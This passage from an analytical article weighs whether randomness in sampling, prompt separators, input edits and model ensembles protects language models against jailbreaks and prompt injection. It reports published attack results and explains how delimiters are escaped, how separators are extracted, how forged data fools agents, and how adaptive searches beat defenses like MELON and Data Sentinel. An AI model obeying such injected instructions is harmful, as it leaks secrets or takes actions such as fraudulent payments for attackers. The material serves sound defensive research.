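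The protection from random sampling therefore depends on how often an attack works, not on how many replies are possible. If an input works on a fraction *p* of draws, sampling provides −log₂ *p* bits of protection against it. For *p* = 90 percent that is 0.15 bits, compared with about 28 for the address of an ordinary Linux library. An attacker who sends the 90-percent input once to each of 10,000 sessions should succeed in about 9,000. An attacker who guesses a 28-bit address once on each of 10,000 machines has about one chance in 27,000 of succeeding on even one.

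A higher temperature doesn't clearly help the defender, because it moves probabilities toward the middle and so helps attacks that usually fail. At temperature 2, the attack's chance of getting "Sure" would fall from 90 to 68 percent, but the chance for a user who makes the forbidden request without any attack would rise from 9 to 22 percent.

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested jailbreaks on five open models and found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the attack success rate by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. The test set had only ten prompts, so each prompt accounted for ten points. They also found that much of the apparent randomness in such tests comes from the grader, a language model that could judge the same reply harmful on one occasion and harmless on the next.

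Erik Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often random sampling changes whether a model complies with a harmful request. He sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge model sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Depending on the model, 72 to 82 percent of the requests got the same verdict all 20 times. Across the five tries at a single temperature, the verdict changed on 12 to 24 percent of requests at temperature 1 and on 5 to 12 percent at temperature 0, where only rounding and an inconsistent judge can make a difference.

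The tests used plain requests rather than jailbreaks, and the models were small. For most requests, random sampling changed the wording of the response but not the decision to comply or refuse. The exceptions were mostly borderline requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, which was examined more closely, the decision was unstable for 89 percent of requests for copyrighted text and for none of the requests about self-harm.

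### A small chance, repeated

Sampling does reduce the success of an input that works on only a few draws, as long as the attacker can't send it again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *N* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* = 0.1 percent and *N* = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent.

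| Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Nearly certain | Nearly certain |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly certain |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 2^28 | 1 in 27 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 268,000 |

An attacker with a 0.1 percent chance of success on each attempt needs 1,000 attempts on average. This is about as hard as guessing a ten-bit random address that changes after every guess, and the Apache server's addresses had more than ten random bits in 2004. Attackers have used repeated sampling to get past the safeguards of language models.

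Failed attempts are also harder to notice. A wrong address usually crashes the program, but a refusal is a normal reply that a popular chatbot gives many times a day. The provider can still limit *N* by blocking accounts that repeatedly send suspicious requests, though an attacker can spread the attempts across many accounts.

### When the formula overstates the risk

The attempts have to be independent. They are not independent at temperature 0, because sending the same text again normally gives the same reply, or if the provider stores answers and reuses them.

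The formula can also overstate the attacker's success when *p* is an average over many different attacks. Suppose attacks succeed on 10 percent of attempts against a tenth of the tasks in a test, and never succeed against the rest. The average is 1 percent per attempt, so the formula gives a 63 percent chance of success after 100 attempts. The attacker will have succeeded only on the vulnerable tenth of the tasks.

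In a prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the rates would have been about 38 percent with ten and 99 percent with 100.

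*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives a formula for such cases. It assumes that each harmful query has its own fixed chance of success and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. For large *N*, the share of queries that have not yet succeeded then shrinks in proportion to

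1 / *N*^α

where α is small if many queries have a chance close to zero. With equal chances, the share would shrink exponentially, which is far faster. Between ten and 100 attempts, the share of attacks that Opus 4.5 withstood fell from 66.4 to 37 percent, which corresponds to an α of about 0.25. At that rate the defender would still withstand about a fifth of the attacks after 1,000 attempts.

On some tasks, an attack may have no realistic chance of success. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8 percent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6 percent within 200 attempts. With safeguards, 57.1 percent succeeded within 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Both settings involved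 the same kind of model and the same kind of randomness, so random sampling can't be what protected the model in the coding environment.

Temperature also affects how many prompts can succeed if an attacker repeats them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) finds that the sampling settings hardly changed the success rate of a single attempt against Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. But at higher temperatures, fewer prompts had a measured success rate of zero, so an attacker who tried many times and kept the best result did much better.

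A real attacker will also change the input after a failure. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested this on seven web-browsing AI agents, with 1,024 tasks each and up to 64 attempts per task. The original injections worked on 0.49 to 4 percent of the tasks, and revising them in response to the agent raised this to between 31 and 95 percent. The average success rate of a single attempt did not predict these results well. On the agent built on GPT-5.5, success rose from 0.49 to 65 percent, whereas 64 independent repeats at the original average rate would have reached about 27 percent. On Sonnet 5 it rose from 2 to 31 percent, whereas the same calculation gives 73 percent.

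### Forecasting failures that tests don't show

A company may test a model on a thousand queries and then serve billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict behavior at the larger scale from the small test. They define a query's elicitation probability as the share of randomly sampled replies that show some unwanted behavior. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 will almost certainly look safe if the tester samples only one reply, but the probability is still measurable.

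They found a regular pattern in the worst queries. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds, then −log *Q*(*n*) falls roughly as a power of *n*. Some invented numbers show how the forecast works:

| Rank of the query | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Worst in 100 | 1 in 100 million (10^−8) | Measured |
| Worst in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10^−4) | Measured |
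| Worst in 10,000 | 1 in 100 (10^−2) | Forecast |
| Worst in 100,000 | 1 in 10 (10^−1) | Forecast |

In this example, every tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent. A test of 1,000 queries would probably show no failure, yet among 100,000 queries, one would work on a tenth of all draws. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

The researchers tested this on Claude models, with up to 100,000 automatically written queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. To save computation, most of the experiments used the probability of one particular harmful answer, which can be calculated without generating any replies. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a simpler statistical method did worse and underestimated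 the risk from the worst query 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for theirs.

Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high when no single query is reliable. For *n* queries with elicitation probabilities *p*~1~ to *p*~n~, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*~1~)(1 − *p*~2~) … (1 − *p*~n~)

If 100,000 queries each have a one in 50,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86 percent. No single query would be reliable enough to share as a working exploit, and a developer would gain almost nothing by blocking one.

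The forecasts assume that users' queries resemble the test queries, so they don't cover attackers who adapt to the model. They also extended to at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, far short of billions. Finding examples of rare behavior still takes a lot of computation. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared methods for training a model to produce such examples. None of the earlier methods beat simply drawing replies until some show the behavior and then training on those.

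### Fifty answers about time

Sampling might still protect against some attacks if separate draws from a model gave very different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and drew 50 answers per request from each model at temperature 1. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

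Average similarity between different models was also high, at 0.71 to 0.82, and two models from the same company once produced an identical motto. Raising the temperature to 2, while filtering out the least likely words, still left 61 percent of pairs with a similarity above 0.8.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ, and 20 to 32 percent of such pairs score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the claim that the metaphors fall into two main groups. In their sample of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river, and the rest used many less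 common images.

The objection is fair, but when four out of five answers use a river, that is still very little variety for a question with no right answer. Neither study tested an attack on a model, and similar wording doesn't prove that the same exploit would work on different copies. The results do suggest that separate samples often express the same idea in different words, even when nobody is steering the model toward that idea.

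### Where randomness helps

Sampling is most useful against an attacker who gets one attempt. An AI agent may read a malicious web page only once, and if the page's hidden instructions work on half of all draws, the agent has an even chance of escaping. An attack that needs ten steps in a row to succeed, each with a 90 percent chance, works only 35 percent of the time. But if 10,000 agents read the first page, about 5,000 of them will follow its instructions. By comparison, an attacker with one guess at each of 10,000 machines protected by ASLR with only 16 bits of randomness would have less than a one-in-six chance of breaking into any of them.

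There is also direct evidence that randomness can make a model safer. *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studied diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks instead of writing from left to right. In each round, the model proposes words for all the blanks at once, keeps the proposals with the highest confidence, and blanks out the others. Under a jailbreak, words of refusal and words of compliance can both be likely at different positions, and keeping only the highest-confidence words tends to discard the refusal.

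Li and colleagues had the model keep proposals at random instead. On LLaDA, an open diffusion model, this lowered the success rate of a standard collection of jailbreaks from 23.95 to 20.65 percent, but it also lowered the score on a test of school mathematics from 74.68 to 63.91 percent, a large loss for a three-point gain in safety. They then used randomness mainly in the early rounds, when the first words set the direction of the reply, and reduced it step by step. This kept most of the benefit, with 21 percent of jailbreaks succeeding, and raised the mathematics score to 71.65 percent.

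The improvement comes from correcting a bias in how the model chose its words. An attacker whose jailbreak fails can still try again. The early randomness alone also did little against the two strongest attacks, which were designed for diffusion models, lowering their success rates on LLaDA from 94 to 90 percent and from 99 to 98 percent. The complete defense lowered those rates to 60 and 52 percent, mostly through a second component that checks the first block of text for signs of a jailbreak and rewrites it.

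## Varied prompts and perturbed inputs

Sampling randomizes what a language model writes, but two sessions can still receive the same input. A developer can also randomize the input by changing the text around a user's message or altering the message itself.

Changing the text around the user's input is the closest language models come to ASLR. An application usually joins its instructions and the user's text into one prompt, and the model has no separate channel for each. Many developers therefore put the user's text between separators, such as curly braces, and tell the model to treat everything inside as data. Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection*, called this protection "very easily defeated". An attacker who knows about the braces can type a closing brace, then an instruction, then an opening brace. The instruction then seems to be outside the braces,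 much as a typed quotation mark can let a visitor's text escape a quoted string in a database query.

### One request in a random wrapper

Polymorphic Prompt Assembling picks new separators for each request, so the attacker doesn't know how to close the wrapper. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, give the example of an agent that summarizes text:

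1. An attacker submits the start of a hamburger recipe, followed by an instruction to ignore it and explain how to make a salad.
2. The software picks one of 84 pairs of separators at random. In the example, the opening separator is the word BEGIN between two rows of zeros, and the closing one has END instead.
3. The software writes this pair into the system prompt, which tells the model that the user's input lies between the two markers, that it should ignore any instructions there, and that it should summarize the text.
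4. It places the attacker's text between the markers and sends everything to the model.

A closing brace, or a marker from one of the other 83 pairs, would just be more text inside the wrapper. The whole procedure takes 0.06 milliseconds.

An attacker who has the list of separators guesses the right pair one time in 84, so the choice has about 6.4 bits of entropy. But some attacks also succeed after a wrong guess. If there are *n* pairs and an attack with the wrong separator succeeds with an average probability *P*, the attacker's chance is

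1/*n* + (*n* − 1)/*n* × *P*

With 84 separator pairs and a *P* of 5 percent, the attacker's chance of success is 6.1 percent, and with a million pairs it is still 5 percent. Additional separators soon stop helping, and the chance then depends almost entirely on *P*. Under ASLR, by contrast, a wrong guess almost always fails, so each additional bit of entropy halves the attacker's chance.

Wang and colleagues therefore also tried to lower *P*. They tested 100 separators against strong attacks, kept the best 20, and had a language model generate variations on them. Long markers with repeated symbols and words such as BEGIN worked best, while emoji never brought the attack success rate below 10 percent. These features make the wrapper easier for the model to recognize but don't make it harder for an attacker to guess.

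### Four models and 1,200 attacks

For the main test, Wang and colleagues collected 1,200 attack texts of twelve kinds and sent each five times to agents built on four models. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, overall and for two of the twelve kinds.

| Model | All attacks | Role playing | Escape characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.83% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 1.92% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
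| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.28% | 10.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.17% | 33.4% | 0.4% |

Escape characters are symbols meant to confuse the model about where one part of the prompt ends and the next begins. In role playing, the attacker asks the model to play a character who doesn't have to follow the model's usual rules, which works equally well inside or outside the wrapper. Role playing succeeded on a third of attempts against Llama.

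These results don't show how much the randomness contributed, because Wang and colleagues didn't run the same attacks on an unprotected agent or on one that always used a single good separator. The wording of the system prompt mattered a great deal. In a separate test on GPT-3.5 using the same list of separators throughout, the success rate ranged from 21 to 95 percent across five phrasings of the rule. The researchers also chose the separators using attacks from the same collection. They left adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense, to future work.

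### A fresh separator for every request

The 84 separator pairs are public and the software keeps reusing them. If a model's reply contains a separator, an attacker can use that separator against later requests. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) replaces the list with single-use separators that the software creates for each request. The software mixes the time, a session number and 16 random bytes, and puts 96 bits of the result into each marker.

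Dorzhiev and Liu tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with an attack text that disguised its instruction by replacing letters with digits and urged the model to act quickly. The attack succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts with the old list and in 38 of 100 with fresh separators. Successes for a second attack fell from 9 to none. On a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, successes for the first attack fell only from 45 to 38, a difference that could be due to chance.

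The drop from 88 to 38 probably has little to do with guessing the separator, because Dorzhiev and Liu used the same fixed attack text each time and no reply in these runs revealed a separator that an attacker could have reused. A more likely explanation is that the new markers are all long and carry the labels BEGIN and END, the form that Wang and colleagues found most effective. Testing one marker of this form, unchanged in every request, would show whether the randomness adds any protection.

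### Why 38 percent remains

An attacker can't guess a 96-bit separator, yet the attack worked in more than a third of attempts. The defense provided 1.4 bits of protection against this attack by the measure used for sampling, −log₂ *p*.

The attack succeeds without closing the wrapper because the separators only label the text, and the model computes its next word from the whole prompt, including what is inside them. Whether the model ignores the attacker's instruction, as the system prompt requires, depends on its training and on how persuasive the attacker's text is. In the database example, a filter could reject any keyword without the secret number before the database ran the query, but nothing comparable enforces the separators in a prompt. With three independent attempts, the attacker would succeed at least once about 76 percent of the time.

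The model can also reveal its separators, because they have to be in its input. One of Dorzhiev and Liu's attack texts contains a request to repeat them, and the model did so in all 30 attempts, with old and new separators alike. If the separators change with every request, a leaked one is useless by the next request, just as a leaked address is useless after re-randomization. Preventing the leak itself would require a separate program that removes separators from the model's replies.

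### Markers that are almost right

Counting guesses also assumes that a wrong separator has no effect. That is true of a database, which accepts only exact syntax, but a language model may treat a similar separator as the real one. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that forge data instead of giving instructions. For example, an attacker might write an email whose body includes a fake second email from a trusted sender. Email software would treat the fake as ordinary text, because it labels quotation marks inside the body as text rather than structure. Language models often mistook it for a real email. Such attacks succeeded 31.3 to 43.3 percent of the time across six models on data in JSON, a common format that relies on braces and quotation marks.

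Choi and colleagues found that agent defenses that let injected instructions succeed at most 0.7 percent of the time let forged data succeed up to 50 percent of the time. Their attackers knew the data format they were imitating, so the results don't show how well a forgery would work against a random separator. But if a model accepts a rough imitation of the separator, an attacker doesn't have to guess it exactly, and the separator's entropy overstates the protection it gives.

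### Random edits and a majority vote

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) randomly alters the user's message to defend against jailbreaks such as GCG, which adds a string of seemingly meaningless characters to a harmful request. GCG finds the string by trying many small changes and keeping those that make the model more likely to comply.

Such strings turned out to be fragile. On two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, some kinds of random edit to just a tenth of the characters in the string cut the attack success rate to below 1 percent. SmoothLLM makes several copies of each message, randomly changes some characters in each, and gets a reply to every copy. An automatic check sorts the replies into harmful and harmless, and the user receives one from the majority. (If the check were perfectly reliable, the developer could block harmful replies directly and wouldn't need a vote.)

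Suppose the software makes nine altered copies, and the attack works on each independently with the same probability. The attack succeeds overall if it works on at least five.

| Chance that the attack works on one altered copy | Chance that it wins the vote |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 2% |
| 40% | 27% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 80% | 98% |

Voting protects better than sampling against attacks that seldom work. An attacker with a 10 percent chance of success per draw would need about ten attempts against sampling, but about 1,100 against voting. However, the defender has to generate nine replies for every message, and the edits slightly reduce the quality of ordinary answers. Voting helps the attacker if an attack works on more than half of the altered copies.

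To calculate how reliable the defense is, Robey and colleagues assumed that every attack string always fails once at least some number *k* of its characters are changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on small versions of the same two models and found that it rarely holds. Changing more characters made attacks succeed less often, but the success rate leveled off above zero. One curve they fitted for Llama 2 starts at 21 percent, falls to about 10 percent after ten changes, and flattens out near 4 percent.

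The curve is an average over many attacks, so a 4 percent success rate could mean that each attack has a 4 percent chance on each copy, or that 4 percent of the attack strings survive almost any edit. In the first case an attack would almost never win a vote, but in the second, voting would stop none of the strings that survive. Kumarappan and Mehrotra replaced the breaking point with a small probability that the attack survives. This gives a more realistic guarantee, but only if that probability holds for each individual attack. They also assumed that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defense.

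Small edits are unlikely to stop an attack written in ordinary sentences, because a model, like a human reader, can understand a sentence with a few wrong letters. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that PAIR, in which one language model writes and revises readable jailbreaks for another, survived more edits than GCG did. Readable attacks are common. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen jailbreak methods on ten models. The most successful method, which rewords a harmful request and presents it as part of a harmless task, worked about two thirds of the time on average. Attackers can also use random edits themselves, as in another method that makes small random changes to a request until one version succeeds.

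### Attacking the average

An attacker who can't predict the random choice can look for an input that works whatever the choice turns out to be. Let *s*(*x*, *r*) be the probability that input *x* succeeds when the defense makes the random choice *r*. Instead of making *s* large for one particular *r*, the attacker tries to make its average large:

*A*(*x*) = average of *s*(*x*, *r*) over all possible *r*

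In practice, the attacker estimates the average by testing each input against a sample of random choices.

Suppose a defense has 84 separators and an attacker has two texts. The first imitates one separator and works 90 percent of the time with it, but only 1 percent of the time with any other. Its average success rate is (0.90 + 83 × 0.01)/84, or about 2 percent. The second does not depend on the separator and works 30 percent of the time with each, so its average is also 30 percent. An attacker who tested with a single separator might choose the first text, although the second is about fifteen times more successful on average.

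Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made this point about image recognition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Some defenses randomly resized or otherwise altered each picture before classifying it, which defeated attacks that relied on exact pixel values. The researchers calculated how a small change to the picture would affect the classifier under many random alterations, averaged the results, and changed the picture accordingly. The resulting picture fooled the classifier under nearly any alteration.

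Optimizing an input for average success across variants doesn't help an attacker guess a memory address. If only one of 2^28 addresses is right and all are equally likely, every fixed guess has the same average success rate of one in 268 million. The highest average success rate that any input can reach is therefore a better measure of a randomized defense than the number of variants. Researchers can calculate this rate for ASLR, but nobody knows how to do so for a language model, so they can only search for strong attacks and report the best they find.

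Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM also resisted a version of GCG adapted to it. GCG chooses characters by calculating how each change would affect the model, and random edits interfere with this. But an attacker who only tries whole messages and scores the replies doesn't need that calculation.

### What adaptive attackers did to published defenses

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied attacks of this kind to twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Each attack repeatedly proposes texts, scores how well they work, keeps the best, and revises them. Depending on the defense, the proposals came from a calculation on the model's internals, a language model trained by trial and error, a search in which a language model revised earlier attempts, or people. Attack success rates against most of the defenses were originally reported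 as near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve.

The table shows some of the results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks with hidden malicious instructions. Each figure is the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded. The fixed attack uses a standard text, and the adaptive one searches for a better text, using up to 800 queries per task.

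| Defense | Llama 3.3 70B, fixed attack | Llama 3.3 70B, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (special markers in the prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request at the end) | 25% | 100% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard (a separate model that detects attacks) | 1% | 61% | 0% | 49% |
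| MELON (compares two runs) | 23% | 95% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so any defense would have looked perfect in that test. Some defenses did help against the adaptive attack, especially Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini and PIGuard on Llama. But PIGuard reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the Llama agent completed from 57 percent to 31 percent. The automated search succeeded in 69 percent of the 29 scenarios that people also attempted. In a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, at least one person succeeded in every one of those scenarios.

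The twelve defenses Nasr and colleagues tested don't include Polymorphic Prompt Assembling or SmoothLLM, and none, as they describe them, draws new random details for each request. The closest are two that rely on information the attacker supposedly lacks. One of them, Data Sentinel, gives a model a secret key to repeat, followed by the suspicious text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails to repeat the key. The attackers found texts that let the model repeat the key but still misled it about its real task, so they didn't have to guess the key.

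MELON runs the agent a second time with a different, harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from an injected instruction. This reverses the test used by Cox and colleagues, who ran variants side by side and treated a difference between them as a sign of attack. An attacker can beat MELON with an instruction that takes effect only in the original run. The search found such instructions for 76 percent of tasks on Llama without knowledge of the defense, and for 95 percent once the attacker knew how MELON worked.

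Randomness would lengthen these searches, because a single try would be a less reliable test of how well a text works. An attacker would need to try two texts about 100 times each to tell which one works 20 percent of the time and which works 10 percent of the time. Against Spotlighting on Llama, the search needed a median of 14 queries to find its first successful text. If each of those queries had to be repeated 100 times, it would need 1,400. Six or seven bits of entropy would cause a similar increase, and a provider would notice that many queries to its own service. But an attacker can run Llama and the published separator software on their own computers, where the provider can't see the queries.

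### A filter outside the model

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as an access code, into a system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round and revised them after seeing the replies. The study compared nine configurations, including one with no defense, and none used randomization. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters turned off.

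Every defense that screened the user's messages or instructed the model eventually failed. Screening lasted 39 rounds, and a list of security rules lasted 49. Fixed tags around the user's text, the defense most similar to Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, lasted 84 rounds, or about 840 messages. Stating the security rules at both the beginning and the end of the prompt worked best, lasting 277 rounds.

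The two configurations with an output filter leaked nothing. The filter is an ordinary program that blocks any reply containing a piece of the system prompt, and no message to the model can change how the filter works. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would add up to 30,000.

The result is less decisive than it sounds because the test, much like the filter, detected leaks by looking for exact matches. A reply that encoded a secret would have escaped both, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. All the other defenses combined also did better than their summary suggests. In 5,000 attacks, the worst reply scored 0.10 on a scale where each exposed secret counted for 0.30, so no reply exposed a secret in a form the test could detect. Most of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

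An output filter works well for secrets because the developer knows exactly which strings to look for. It can't catch every harmful answer or determine whether the user wanted a payment that an agent is about to make. Keeping secrets out of the prompt, which Deep and colleagues also recommend, is even simpler, since a model can't reveal a password it never received.

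## Ensembles, fine-tuned variants and different models

Random separators and random edits change the input, but every session still runs on the same weights. A developer can also vary the model itself. The smallest change is to give one model several roles. Larger changes are fine-tuning several variants of one base model, retraining the same design from a different random start, or using models from different developers. An ensemble is a group of such models that work on the same task, with a rule for combining their answers.

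### The rule for combining three models

Suppose an attacker wants an AI system to make a fraudulent payment, and the attack has a 30 percent chance of fooling each of the system's three models, independently of the others. If all three must approve the payment, the attack succeeds with probability 0.3^3, or 2.7 percent. If a majority is enough, the probability is 3 × 0.3^2 × 0.7 + 0.3^3, or 21.6 percent. If the software picks one model at random to decide, the probability is 30 percent. If each model can make payments on its own, the attacker has to fool only one, and the probability is 1 − 0.7^3, or 65.7 percent.

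Models with a weakness in common don't fail independently. Suppose that 60 percent of the time all three share one outcome, so that the attack fools either all of them or none, and that they are independent the rest of the time. The chance of fooling all three is then

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.027 = 0.19

which is seven times as high as before.

| Who must approve the payment | Attack succeeds, independent models | Attack succeeds, outcome shared 60% of the time | Honest payments blocked |
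|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.7% | 19.1% | 14.3% |
| At least two | 21.6% | 26.6% | 0.7% |
| One picked at random | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| Any one of them | 65.7% | 44.3% | 0.01% |

The last column assumes that each model independently rejects 5 percent of honest payments. The rule that is hardest for attackers to beat also rejects the most honest payments.

Adding models doesn't prevent shared failures, in which the attack gets past every model at once. If ten models all had to approve and failed independently, the attack would succeed about six times in a million. With the shared outcomes, it would still succeed 18 percent of the time.

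Requiring unanimous approval resembles the N-variant systems of Cox and colleagues, which stop when two variants disagree. Cox and colleagues chose the variants' addresses so that no address was valid in both, which meant an attack relying on a specific address could not work on both. Training two language models does not guarantee that an attack on one will fail on the other, so a developer has to measure how often the same attack works on both.

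### One model in several roles

A developer can have one copy of a model act and a second copy, with a different system prompt, check the action. The two copies have the same weights, so they differ only in the text they receive.

The system prompt can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) gave 100 different system prompts to Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B and tested each version with about 2,600 attack texts. The attack success rate ranged from 22 to 80 percent. These figures probably overstate the harm, because the study's main test counts almost any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success.

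The range shows that some system prompts are much safer than others. It doesn't show that the versions have different weaknesses, since the attacks that work under the safest prompt may work under all the others. A developer who found the 22-percent prompt should use it everywhere, because switching at random between the best and the worst prompt would give an average of 51 percent.

Another result in the study suggests that the versions have much in common. For each of 21 versions, Helm and colleagues searched 220 candidates for the best defensive example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, to put in front of each prompt. The same example was best for 10 of the 21, and it worked well on the other versions too.

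### Fine-tuned variants of one base model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's customer-service conversations. This changes the model's weights, and the company can keep the new weights private. But many companies start from the same few public models, which an attacker can download.

*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the private variants inherit their base models' weaknesses. The researchers built jailbreaks on several public models with GCG, the method that searches for strings of seemingly meaningless characters, and tried them on five fine-tuned variants of each model. Jailbreaks built on a variant's own base model worked significantly better than those built on an unrelated model. The researchers could also predict from the base model's internal activity which jailbreaks were likely to transfer,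 without looking at the variants. Much of what makes an attack transfer is therefore present before fine-tuning.

A fine-tuned model can inherit a weakness even when a particular exploit for it stops working. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) studied models that take images as well as text, and found that an image that jailbreaks the base model often fails after the whole model is fine-tuned. The variants still had the weakness, and the researchers could exploit it by building images that worked across many slightly altered copies of the base. In 2018, the same approach defeated defenses that randomly altered pictures. Fine-tuning can thus break a particular exploit, as a new compiler seed does, but an attacker who prepares for variation does the extra work only once.

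Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, so some variants may be easier to attack than the base model. A compiler that works correctly doesn't have this problem, because every variant it produces keeps the program's intended behavior.

### The same training with a different seed

Training a model involves many random choices, including the initial weights. A developer who repeats the training with a different seed gets a model whose weights differ throughout. Retraining this way is the closest equivalent to a diversifying compiler, since the design and the data stay the same.

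*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested this idea on a model that detects malicious software. An attacker who had only a copy trained with a different seed could produce files that fooled the real system. An attacker who trained more copies and looked for files that fooled them together succeeded almost as often as one who attacked the real system directly.

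The system was not a language model, so this evidence is indirect. But it shows that two models can have entirely different weights and still make the same mistakes. A new seed changes the exact addresses that memory attacks depend on, but attacks on a trained model depend on what it has learned, and two models trained on the same data learn much the same thing.

The method would also be expensive. Homescu and colleagues could compile another copy of Firefox for less than a cent, but retraining a large language model costs about as much as training it the first time.

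### Attacks that cross from one developer to another

Evidence against relying on models from different developers for protection dates back to 2023, when Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced GCG and, according to Helm and colleagues, showed that attacks transfer between models. Such models should still offer the most protection, because they differ in their data, design and safety training.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, studied why a jailbreak that works on one model can also work on another. A model turns each text into long lists of numbers, called representations, before it computes the next word. Two models have similar representations if they represent the same texts as alike. Across 20 open models and 33 kinds of jailbreak, a jailbreak was more likely to transfer when the two models had similar representations of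 harmless texts and when it worked strongly on the first model.

They then tested whether similarity causes transfer by training some models to imitate the answers of others. The similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in the pair that changed most. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitating model then transferred more often to the model it imitated, even though the training used only harmless requests. This is stronger evidence than a correlation. It also means that a developer who trains a model on a rival's answers may unintentionally make the two models less diverse.

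How well similarity predicts transfer can depend on whether the models are related. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) measured how well GCG strings transferred between models. Transfer rose with similarity within families of related models (rank correlation 0.91), but tended to fall with it between families (−0.34). *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) also found that optimized strings could transfer between related models, but strings built on Mistral and Qwen models never worked on a defended Llama model.

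The type of attack may explain part of the disagreement. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks in ordinary language transferred far more often than those that relied on ciphers. A string of odd characters may likewise depend on quirks of one model family, while a persuasive paragraph relies on the ability to understand and follow instructions, which every useful model needs.

### Two public competitions

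The best evidence on attacks written by people comes from two competitions in which participants tried to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Models from the same developer had similar weaknesses, and attacks that worked on robust models tended to work on others too. One attack text, with only the harmful request changed, succeeded in 45 to 58 percent of the test scenarios on three of Google's Gemini models and in 33 percent on models from two other companies.

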